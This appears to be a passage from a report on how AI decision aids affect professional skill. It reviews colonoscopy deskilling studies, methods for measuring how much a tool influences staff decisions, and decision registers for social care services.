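A call screener who has never worked without a risk score may not notice when the score is wrong, even if she has plenty of time and the override form is short. An employer also can't stop using a tool unless its staff can do the work without it. If a hospital's doctors have lost that ability, the hospital has to keep the software through price rises, faults and unwelcome updates, whatever its policy on who decides.

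People use the word "deskilling" for several problems. An experienced professional may get worse at a task because she practises it less. A trainee may never learn to do it. Someone who learns from a tool may pick up its mistakes and be confidently wrong in the same cases. These problems need different remedies. Practice might restore a faded skill fairly quickly, but the trainee needs teaching, and someone who has learned the tool's mistakes has to discover them before she can unlearn them.

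Colonoscopy is a good place to look for fading skill because doctors perform it often and many hospitals already record how often each doctor finds adenomas, which are benign growths that can become cancer. The doctor, called an endoscopist, examines the bowel through a camera, and AI software draws a box on the screen around anything suspicious.

### A fall in Poland, no clear change in Norway

Four Polish centres introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021, in a trial that switched it on automatically on some days and off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and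 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 endoscopists were veterans, averaging 27.6 years' experience.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers expected AI to raise detection and the gain to last. Among the seven inexperienced endoscopists, the detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, and was 36.3% after they stopped using it. Among the six experienced endoscopists, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate.

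| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Retrospective, before and after | Prospective, three phases in a fixed order |
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced |
| Unassisted procedures | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| AI use during the "after" period | Continued on other days | Had ended |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp that the endoscopist judged to be at least 5 mm |
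| Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Inexperienced 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34); experienced 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that endoscopists became less likely to find something. The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The interval for the inexperienced group includes a fall from 31.9% to about 27%, and the interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Both intervals exclude the Polish estimate of 0.69, but they overlap with the interval around it.

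The apparent rise in the inexperienced endoscopists' detection rate, from 31.9% to 36.3%, comes mostly from a change in who did the procedures. Two of the seven did 26% of the group's procedures before AI and 51% after it, and both had above-average detection rates from the start. Three others did only 56 procedures between them in the last phase. If all seven had kept their original shares, the final rate would have been about 30%. The odds ratio of 1.03 takes account of who did each procedure, so it shows almost no change.

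It doesn't take account of the patients, though, who also changed. In the last phase, the inexperienced group's patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely. These endoscopists had also gained about 17 months of experience since the first phase. If a junior doctor's detection rate stays level while she gains experience and sees patients with more polyps, she may have lost some skill. This argument is weaker for the experienced group, which had less to learn and whose patients changed less.

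### Reasons to doubt the Polish fall

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the four centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the researchers didn't know how long each inspection took, or why more than a third of the patients were examined.

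Detection was also fairly low with the software on. The rate was 25.3% across 734 AI-assisted procedures, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced, although the difference could be chance. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, so the assisted rate in Poland should probably have been higher if a loss of unaided skill was the only change. Different patients or a faster pace would lower detection with or without the software, but so would a general loss of concentration caused by the software. The assisted rate therefore doesn't show whether the software caused the decline.

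The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12 percentage points. An unusually high rate tends to drop back towards the average even if nothing else changes. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 procedures. This is somewhat reassuring, but there were too few to rule out a change.

The researchers called their study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. Sánchez also treats the Polish result as an early signal because it comes from a single before-and-after study.

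### What could reconcile the two studies

Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped and had time to recover. The amount of use doesn't explain the difference. The experienced Norwegians did an average of 181 procedures each with AI. The Polish study counted about 39 per endoscopist, though this leaves out screening and the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre.

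A Japanese study makes the explanation about continued use less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that had AI in half its endoscopy rooms for three years. Its endoscopists therefore did unassisted procedures while AI was still in use, much as in Poland. The analysis covered 4,712 procedures by 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Their unaided detection did not decline. Those who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. But three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss, or for an early dip like the Polish one to pass. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the study took place at a single centre and that its authors included developers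 of the AI system.

The choice of outcome may matter more. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, describe a meta-analysis of 28 trials in which AI helped mainly by finding very small growths. If endoscopists leave these to the software, they will probably get worse at spotting them unaided. That loss would show up in the Polish measure, but the Norwegian one largely excludes growths smaller than 5 mm. Both studies could then be right, and the Polish headline figure would overstate how much the loss matters to patients, because very small growths are less likely to be dangerous.

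The experienced Norwegians may also have used AI too little to become dependent on it. Their detection rate didn't rise with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues think they may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing.

### Lost skill or less attention

Three months seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI had left the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. If so, they still had the ability but used it less. In an eye-tracking study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on, which fits this explanation.

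If a hospital withdraws a tool, doctors who have only stopped searching carefully might start again within days, once they know it will no longer prompt them, but those who have lost the ability to search unaided would need retraining while patients waited.

Either way, a real fall would make the software look more useful than it is. A manager who saw only the Polish figures from after AI arrived, 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it, would conclude that AI adds about three percentage points and that withdrawing it would harm patients. She would not know that the same doctors had managed 28.4% before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials could mislead in the same way if doctors in the unassisted group regularly use AI for other patients.

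Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort scanning for polyps may spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth, much as people with calculators do less long division. They think reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities that staff need if the software is absent or misleading, and they recommend periods of routine work with the AI off. They also say that someone has to decide which tasks can pass to AI, and a hospital that lets a skill lapse without that decision has let the task pass by default.

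### Trainees who learn with the tool

The Polish study cannot show what happens to trainees, because every endoscopist in it had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to the editorial on the Japanese study, the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but even they had done that many.

The most direct evidence on trainees, from Kraków, is encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Training involved at least 500 supervised procedures. Over their first 1,000 independent colonoscopies each, all performed without AI, the doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others.

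They also appear to have spent about a minute longer on each inspection, though this figure was missing for 38% of procedures. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that trainees learned to look carefully because they had to check each of the software's frequent false alarms. Trainees might therefore develop better habits with a tool that is often obviously wrong than with one that is nearly always right.

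However, only six people performed the 6,000 procedures, so the results are much better evidence about those six than about the effects of training. The study was retrospective, and the three who trained with AI may have been more careful to begin with or had better mentors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a gap of about five points between two groups of three could easily arise without AI.

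In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees will look for the software's markings instead of polyps. Results from assisted work cannot settle this disagreement. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a randomised trial in which trainees with AI had a detection rate 13 percentage points higher than trainees without it. Both sides would predict that result, because a trainee who follows the markings will also find more polyps while the markings are there.

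These results may not apply to social workers or teachers, because neither the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews nor the studies of AI marking tested what staff could do without the tool after a period of using it. There is still reason for concern about new staff. If assessment conversations get shorter, as they did in the Swindon pilot, a newly qualified social worker who completes 100 assessments gets 50 hours of practice instead of 150. She loses little if she spends the saved time with clients, but if she takes on more cases instead, she might get more practice at correcting drafts than at deciding what to ask.

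### Learning the tool's mistakes

Suppose a new teacher learns to mark essays by comparing her marks with those of software that is too generous to essays with long introductions. After a year her marks agree with the software's almost every time, and her head of department takes this as a sign that both are reliable. If the school then withdraws the software, she will still be too generous to those essays. Asking her to mark before she sees the software's mark would not expose the problem, because she now makes the same error.

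The Kraków study offers slight evidence that colonoscopy trainees do not learn to overlook what the software overlooks. The meta-analysis of 28 trials found that AI did not significantly improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss. Yet the doctors in Kraków who trained with AI found these lesions in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the conventionally trained doctors. However, the meta-analysis pooled different systems, so the Kraków software may not have had this weakness, and the comparison involves the same six doctors.

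### A study that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work with and without AI in a random order. Random order would help separate the tool's effect from the effect of time, which the Norwegian trial could not do because everyone went through the phases in the same order. Researchers would need to measure how well endoscopists work unaided before they start using AI, while they use it regularly, and several times after they stop, to see whether any loss of skill fades. They should count growths of every size but report the dangerous ones separately.

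Such a trial would need about 3,400 unaided procedures in each period it compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 25%. It would need more than that because one doctor's procedures tend to resemble each other. The experienced Norwegians did a little over 1,000 in each phase.

Researchers could also ask the same doctors to find every polyp in a set of recorded examinations. Doctors who did as well as before on the recordings but worse in the clinic would probably still have the skill but be paying less attention. The recordings should include polyps that the software misses, because a doctor's judgement matters most there, and her average can stay level while she gets worse at finding them. A trial of trainees would have to randomly assign many more than six people to learn with or without AI, then follow them into independent practice.

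In a similar trial in social work, newly qualified staff could interview actors playing people with scripted needs. Researchers could then count how many of those needs each social worker identified without a draft to work from. Judging the right level of support would be harder, since experienced assessors may disagree about it.

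## Measuring who is deciding

An employer that wants to know whether its staff or a tool is deciding usually starts with how often staff agree with the tool, because the software already holds the data. This rate can mislead, whether it is high and suggests deference or low and suggests independence.

Suppose two doctors each agree with a yes-or-no tool in about 90% of cases. One never looks at the tool's output. She and the tool are each right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, so they agree in 90.5% of cases. The other doctor copies the tool's answer in nine cases out of ten without reading the file, and gives the opposite answer in the tenth.

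The tool influences the two doctors to different degrees. For yes-or-no decisions, its influence is the probability of a yes decision if the tool's output is yes, minus the probability of a yes decision if the output is no, for the same cases. It is zero for the doctor who never looks at the output. Her colleague decides yes 90% of the time if the output is yes and 10% of the time if it is no, so the tool's influence on him is 80 percentage points.

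The comparison has to involve the same cases because most patients for whom the tool outputs yes should get a yes. If half of all patients should, the doctor who never looks at the output will say yes to 90.5% of the patients for whom it is yes, and to 9.5% of the others. This 81-point difference arises only because she and the tool are assessing the same patients. From the records alone, she looks slightly more dependent on the tool than her colleague does.

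Asking staff how much they rely on a tool is a weak measure of how much they actually rely on it. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

### A thousand decisions

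Suppose social workers decide 1,000 cases, each with a yes-or-no answer. They record a judgement before they see the tool's output and make a final decision afterwards. Their first judgement matches the tool's answer in 750 cases. In the other 250, exactly one of the two is right. After seeing the output, the workers switch to the tool's answer in 150 of those 250 cases, so agreement rises to 900, or 90%. An expert panel then works out which was right in each of the 250 initial disagreements.

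| | Worker switched to the tool's answer | Worker kept her own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool was right | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Worker was right | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 250 |

The switch rate is 150 out of 250, or 60%. It shows how often workers switched to the tool's answer, but not whether they were right to. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures of that in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Correct reliance on the tool, which they call relative AI reliance, is the share of cases in which a worker adopted the tool's answer, out of those where she was wrong at first and the tool was right. Here it is 90 out of 130, or 69%. Correct self-reliance is the share in which she kept her own answer, out of those where she was right at first and the tool was wrong, which here is 60 out of 120, or 50%.

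The tool helped to correct 90 mistakes, but because of it 60 people got a wrong decision after a worker had initially reached the right one. In total, 150 decisions changed, for a net gain of 30 right ones. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see a rise of three percentage points and might wrongly think that the tool played a minor part.

The workers did show some skill in choosing when to switch. Switching in a random 60% of the disagreements would have corrected 78 mistakes and introduced 72, a gain of only six. Their final answers were right in 150 of the 250 disputed cases, more than the 120 for their first judgements and the 130 for the tool. That meets Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance, although the workers abandoned half of their correct first judgements.

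Either reliance measure is easy to misread without the other. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, with AI advice that was wrong half the time by design. Participants who received advice without an explanation adopted 29.6% of the correct advice that contradicted them, and kept 71.9% of their own correct answers when the advice was wrong. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, about as often as to correct advice, and mostly kept their first answer in both cases. The researchers nevertheless took the 71.9% to mean that people could often recognise wrong advice. When the software highlighted the words behind its advice, participants switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, which is better evidence that they were telling good advice from bad.

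A change can also improve one measure and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to keep their own correct answers. A single combined score can hide such a trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by two to four percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, participants with explanations correctly overrode it in 37.7% of cases, compared with 40.0% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

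Neither reliance measure covers the 750 cases in which the worker and the tool agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues leave these out because, when all the answers are the same, nobody can tell whether the worker relied on the tool or on their own judgement. If both were wrong in 50 of these cases, the tool may have reassured workers who would otherwise have looked again, and this audit would not detect that.

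Published figures are a poor guide to what an employer should expect from its own staff. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. A service therefore has to collect its own data. The methods below are ordered from the weakest evidence of influence to the strongest.

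### Override logs, reading time and edit distance

In the example, an override log would show 100 overrides in 1,000 cases. It would look the same if the workers had agreed with the tool from the start in the other 900. The log also misses disagreement when caseworkers change the tool's inputs instead of overriding it.

Logs are still useful for noticing change. If overrides fall from 100 to 40 per 1,000 cases in the month a new approval form arrives, and neither the cases nor the software has changed, the manager should suspect the form. To make that connection, she needs a dated log and a record of each change to the software and the procedure.

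Logs of who consulted a tool can make its effect appear to run in the wrong direction. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a child protection service in the western United States whose teams could consult a risk score when deciding which referrals to screen in. The teams screened in 46% of children when they had used the score and 39% when they had not, which makes it appear that the score made them more likely to intervene.

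But a technical limitation meant that the score could appear only in morning meetings. Morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average predicted risk was the same. If all the recorded use took place in the morning, morning teams would have screened in about 54% of children when they didn't use the score, and a smaller share when they did. Haim and Vaithianathan used the difference between mornings and afternoons to estimate the tool's effect, and found a slight decrease in screening in that was mostly not statistically significant. They also found that the tool's effects weakened over time, so a single audit soon after launch could overstate them. One weakness of their estimate is that they lacked precise records of which meetings took place in the morning before the tool was introduced.

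Reading time is most informative when it is very short, like the 1.2 seconds per claim that ProPublica reported at Cigna. A doctor who takes four minutes may have studied the file, read the tool's summary twice, or been interrupted by a phone call. Reading time therefore needs a realistic minimum, which an employer could set by timing a few careful staff.

Edit distance is least reliable when the decision depends on a few words. In a three-page care assessment, changing the level of need from "moderate" to "high" alters one word but gives the client a different care package. Someone could also rewrite everything except "moderate", which would produce a large edit distance without changing the tool's decision. An auditor would do better to record whether the level of need changed. This record would still miss the influence of a draft that someone read and discarded, as the New York staff may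 have done with some of the replies they didn't use.

### Recorded first judgements

The table above exists only because the workers recorded a judgement before they saw the output. An employer that wants such a table needs software that hides the output until the worker has recorded a judgement, and a way to find out whether the worker or the tool was right. The employer can check only the cases where the two disagreed, so the panel in the example had 250 files to review instead of 1,000. The panel should not know which answer came from the tool. Where there is no accepted right answer, as is often the case in homelessness services, the employer can still calculate the switch rate.

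Some switches have nothing to do with the tool, because people sometimes change their minds when they look at a case twice. An auditor can allow for this by asking workers to reconsider a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output. If they change their answer in 5% of those cases, the tool probably did not cause all 150 switches.

Recording a judgement first also changes the behaviour the auditor wants to measure. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers at a Chinese university invented classroom scenarios with AI recommendations, half of them deliberately misleading. Trainees who recorded their own judgement first had about 60% lower odds of completely reproducing a misleading recommendation than those who saw the recommendation first. So if staff normally read the tool's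 output first, an audit that has them record their own judgement beforehand will make them look more independent than they are.

An employer can check whether asking for a first judgement changes how staff use the tool by asking for one only in a random sample of cases. If final decisions match the tool's in 90% of the sample and 96% of other cases, the tool probably has more influence in ordinary practice than the sample suggests. The sample should also be small enough for staff to take it seriously. A worker who has to enter a first judgement in every case, knowing she can change it a minute later, may start typing whatever comes to mind. Her later switches would then exaggerate the tool's influence.

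Even careful first judgements leave the tool's influence uncertain, because they show only how workers responded to the output they received. Nobody knows what workers would have done in the 750 cases of agreement if the tool had contradicted them. Its influence across all 1,000 cases could be anywhere from 15 percentage points, if they would never have switched, to 90, if they always would have. It is probably well below 90, since many of the 750 were presumably easy cases in which a contradiction would have looked absurd. To narrow the range further, someone has to observe how workers respond when the tool gives different output for similar cases.

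### Comparing cases around a threshold

If a tool sets a default for scores above a cut-off, as Allegheny's does, an auditor can look for a jump in decisions at that point. Suppose staff investigate 46% of families who score 16, 49% of those who score 17 and 74% of those who score 18, where a default to investigate begins. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have investigated about 52% of those who score 18, so the default seems to add about 22 percentage points.

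A threshold comparison uses existing records, doesn't require agreement on the right answer and doesn't change anyone's treatment. A faulty tool can create a similar comparison by accident, as the wrong scores in Allegheny did, but an auditor can't plan for that. She needs a cut-off that actually changes something, many cases near it, and preferably the exact risk estimate behind each score, because even the step from 17 to 18 on a 20-point scale can include a real difference in risk.

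Grimon and Mills point out that designs of this kind identify effects only at the cut-off. Even if the default decides most cases at 18, an auditor can't infer from this how staff treat a score of 8. The jump also measures only the effect of the default, not the effect of the score itself. If staff followed the score closely across the whole scale, and nothing special happened at 18, decisions would rise smoothly with the score. The auditor would find no jump and might wrongly conclude that the tool had no influence.

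Staff can bias the comparison by changing an answer on the form to raise the score of a family they are worried about from 17 to 18. The families on either side of the cut-off will then no longer be alike. An unusual number of cases just above the cut-off is a warning sign. The auditor should also check whether anything else begins at the same score, such as an extra home visit or a different supervisor.

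### Seeded errors

An auditor can plant errors in a tool's output to test whether staff would catch real ones. Suppose she plants 60 in copies of the output and reviewers catch 45. The catch rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 86%. Halving that range would take about 240 errors. If the 60 errors were split evenly among ten reviewers, one who caught four of her six could have a true catch rate anywhere from 22% to 96%, which is far too uncertain to justify praising or disciplining her.

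A reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error, so the test also needs correct outputs for comparison. Suppose the right answer in all 60 cases is yes, and each seeded error changes the tool's answer to no. Reviewers who see the errors still say yes in 45 cases (75%), while other reviewers who see the correct outputs for the same cases say yes in 57 (95%). The tool's influence on these cases is 20 percentage points. Without the comparison, the auditor would blame the tool for all 15 missed errors, although reviewers would probably have got about three of those cases wrong anyway.

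The result depends heavily on which errors the auditor chooses. Reviewers will probably catch more misspelt names than omissions. It therefore makes sense to copy mistakes the tool has made, including omissions, and to report the catch rate for each kind separately.

The frequency of errors matters too, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* estimates that there are three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening, whereas laboratory search tasks often include a target in half of the trials. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect of this difference in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer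 did not become noticeably more common. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the normal workload than in that session.

That study did not involve an AI tool, but an audit with too many seeded errors could overstate reviewers' vigilance in the same way. But a realistic error rate requires much more reviewing time. If one output in 20 contains a seeded error, reviewers must read 1,200 outputs to see 60 errors, which takes 100 hours at five minutes per output. If half the outputs contained one, it would take ten hours, but the reviewers would be alert to errors from the second case.

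Regular seeding, if also used to keep staff alert, may change how readily they report errors without making them better at spotting them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested a screening method that inserted known cases among the real ones. In the first laboratory experiment, people's threshold for reporting a tumour shifted, but neither experiment gave convincing evidence that they became better at telling tumours from healthy tissue than under the usual double screening. A rising catch rate may similarly mean that reviewers have become readier to reject everything, so the auditor should keep checking how they treat correct outputs.

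### Seeding errors in live care

Planting an error in a current case puts a real person at risk. If the 60 errors above had been in live care assessments, the 15 that reviewers missed could have led to 15 people getting the wrong support. An auditor could correct each error before a decision is made, but other staff may act on the record before then. For example, a colleague who reads a planted false report of suicidal thoughts may ring the client's family that afternoon.

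Adding whole invented cases to the workload avoids falsifying anyone's record, but each one takes up time that a real person may need. In a service that books the 200 highest-scoring referrals, an invented patient with a high score also takes a real patient's place, unless someone removes the invented referral before booking.

Testing reviewers on closed cases is usually safer because nobody's care depends on the result. An auditor can copy last year's finished assessments into a separate system, remove names and outcomes, and insert errors into some of the drafts. However, reviewers will know that it is a test, can't ring the client, and may remember the case. The auditor can make the exercise more realistic by using files from another team and allowing only the usual number of minutes for each. If an error concerns something a client said or did, reviewers may need to watch a simulated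 interview before they check the draft.

Seeding errors in live care is hard to justify unless closed or simulated cases cannot answer the question and someone can reliably stop each error before it affects anyone. Those conditions might hold for an image that a second radiologist always reads before the patient gets a result. They will rarely hold for social work records, which many people read and copy. Staff should know in advance that their employer seeds errors, even if they don't know when. They should also know that the employer won't use the results to rank them, or they will spend their time looking for planted mistakes.

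### Withholding the output at random

Random assignment gives the strongest evidence because it removes the usual differences between cases with and without the output. The simplest version is to run the tool on every case but hide the output in a random half. If the social workers in the example had not recorded first judgements, their decisions would match the output in about 75% of cases when it was hidden and about 90% when it was visible. The difference of 15 percentage points is the net share of decisions that moved towards the tool. Staff keep their normal routine, so the audit avoids the problem found in Yan's experiment.

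The auditor has to compare individual decisions as well as totals. If 75 of the 150 switches were from yes to no and 75 from no to yes, the workers would approve the same number of cases with or without the tool. In Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, the overall rate of investigation similarly stayed the same, but teams with access to the score investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those in better health.

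Withholding a tool's score in some cases can also show whether the decisions it changed were better, without a panel to judge each case. The February 2026 version of Grimon and Mills's paper reports that, across all children in the trial, access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. An older version reported a 29% reduction.

A trial like this needs careful assignment. Grimon and Mills kept each household in the same group if someone reported it again, so that a household without a score didn't acquire one later. They note that an earlier trial elsewhere assigned teams by day, which made households with repeated referrals more likely to have a score at some point. Even with a good design, workers who see scores for half their cases may start to apply what they have learned from those scores to the other half, and the trial would then understate the tool's influence.

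An average effect can hide large differences between groups. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a child protection score in Northampton County using 4,752 child referrals. When supervisors could see the score, foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, while decisions about lower-risk children changed little. A service that reported only the average might call the tool's influence small, even though the tool was affecting the most serious decisions.

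Withholding a tool's output for half the clients becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence that the tool helps. This design also compares the tool's output only with no output. To measure influence in the strict sense, a researcher has to show different outputs for the same kind of case.

### Two scores for the same applicant

It would be wrong to show admissions officers a falsely low score to see whether they reject the applicant. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided this in a field experiment at a highly selective American university, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission using the same method and the same kinds of information, but trained one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, so neither score was known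 to be the worse one. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 admissions cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score, from 1 to 10, to show the officers, who did not know which model it came from.

The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73%. Among these, the university admitted about 4.4% of the applicants whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The estimated effect of showing the higher score was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33 (p = 0.21), so it could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues call this effect "algorithmic sensitivity". It is the same as the influence measure, except that it compares a higher and a lower score instead of a yes and a no.

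Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, but this would be true even if no officer had ever looked at a score, because the models had learned to predict what officers usually do. Lee and colleagues nevertheless take the pattern as a sign that the scores affected decisions. The experiment shows how a tool's output can match decisions closely without changing many of them.

The result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the scores had no influence. The confidence interval rules out an effect of more than about one percentage point, but because only 4% of applicants get in, an effect of one point would still improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The researchers also found no consistent effect among the 3,561 applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who were more likely to get in.

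Where the two scores differed, they were on average only about two points apart. Officers may have ignored the scores, or used them while sensibly treating a 6 and an 8 as much the same. Lee and colleagues say that their design cannot distinguish these explanations. Very few applicants had scores six points apart, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if a 3 became a 9. Officers could also use the scores to decide which applications to read first, but the experiment measured only admission, so it would have missed any effect on reading order.

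The setting probably helped the officers stay independent. They were experienced, they read essays and recommendation letters that the score left out or reflected only in part, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. Allegheny's high-risk protocol, by contrast, sets a default, so the admissions result is weak evidence about a service like that.

The design still leaves some ethical problems. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had a real consequence for any applicant whose displayed score was the lower of the two, although they found no measurable harm to any group. An ethics board approved the study. The university had already decided to use a score, so some model would have scored the applicants anyway, and nobody could have said beforehand which model would be fairer to them.

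An employer could use the same approach when a supplier releases a new version of a tool. If tests show that the old and new versions are about equally accurate, it could run both for a few months and randomly choose which output staff see. The cases in which the versions disagree would show how much the tool's answer influences staff decisions. But the employer would need many cases. If staff approve about 40% of cases, an 80% chance of detecting an influence of five percentage points requires about 3,000 cases in which the versions disagree. If they disagree in one case in five, that means 15,000 cases in total. A council that completes 2,000 assessments a year could not do this alone, but several councils with the same tool could pool their cases.

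## Working practices that keep the choice explicit

An employer that has measured a tool's influence still has to decide how much influence the tool should have. Seven working practices can force that decision and help staff stay independent afterwards. Yan's experiment tested one of them, independent-first working. The evidence for the other six comes mostly from studies of the problems they are meant to prevent.

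### Listing decisions instead of software

A decision register lists the decisions a service makes, who makes each one and what a tool may contribute to it. A list of approved software would be easier to compile, but it would not distinguish between the very different ways staff can use one product. The expert in the Cornwall case used Copilot both to correct her spelling and to write an entire report from her notes, and an employer that had approved "Copilot" would have approved both uses.

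Peterborough's council built an assistant called Hey Geraldine from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist. It has answered over 1,200 questions from staff, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). Asking it which form to use is harmless, but deciding whether someone needs a hoist is a professional judgement. A register entry would state whether staff may take that answer from software.

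General principles can't keep the choice explicit. Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care* tells staff that AI should support person-centred practice, "not replace professional judgement". The council could keep that wording if its software went from typing up assessments to suggesting the level of need, so a manager couldn't use the wording to spot the change.

Schools have something closer to a register. Under government-backed guidance, staff may use AI to draft support plans for pupils with special educational needs but should not let it decide whether a pupil has such needs, according to Schools Week's *DfE guidance suggests using AI to draft SEND support plans*. To complete the register, a school would only have to add who makes that decision.

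Many councils probably have more to do. Of 110 English councils that answered a Local Government Association survey in late 2025, 79% used AI in children's services but only 4% had an AI strategy specific to those services, according to Mondaq's *Children’s Social Care Needs Safer Data Sharing*. MHCLG Digital's *From engagement to delivery* (2026) reports that the government is funding the Association to help produce a standard template that combines data protection, equality and other assessments for any AI tool. The template should make software easier to approve, but each service will still have to list its own decisions. A small team may have only four or five worth listing, but agreeing who makes them will be harder than listing them.

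### One entry, before and after an update

Suppose a council's referral desk receives 400 referrals a month. A duty social worker reads each one and gives it a priority, which determines how soon someone visits. The desk's software summarises the referrals. The supplier then releases a version that also suggests a priority. The council's register entry might change like this.

| | Summarises the referral | Suggests a priority |
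|---|---|---|
| Decision | How soon someone visits | How soon someone visits |
| Who decides | Duty social worker | Duty social worker |
| What the software may contribute | A summary | A summary, and a suggested priority that appears after the worker has entered her own |
| What it may not do | Suggest a priority or reorder the list | Fill in the priority, reorder the list or close a referral |
| Version | 4.1 | 4.2 |
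| Reason required | One line for every priority | One line for every priority, whether or not it matches the suggestion |
| Unassisted cases | One referral in 20, without the summary | One referral in 20, without the summary or the suggestion |
| What triggers a review | Any new kind of output | Agreement of 84% or more in a month, against a starting rate of 80% |
| Who reviews it | Practice panel | Practice panel, within 30 days |
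| Who approved the entry | Head of adult social care, 2 March | Head of adult social care, 14 September |

The supplier calls the new feature "smarter triage" in its release notes. If there were no register, the desk manager would probably switch it on, since the social workers would still be setting the priorities. But she can see that the register entry forbids suggestions, so she leaves the feature off and asks the head of adult social care about it.

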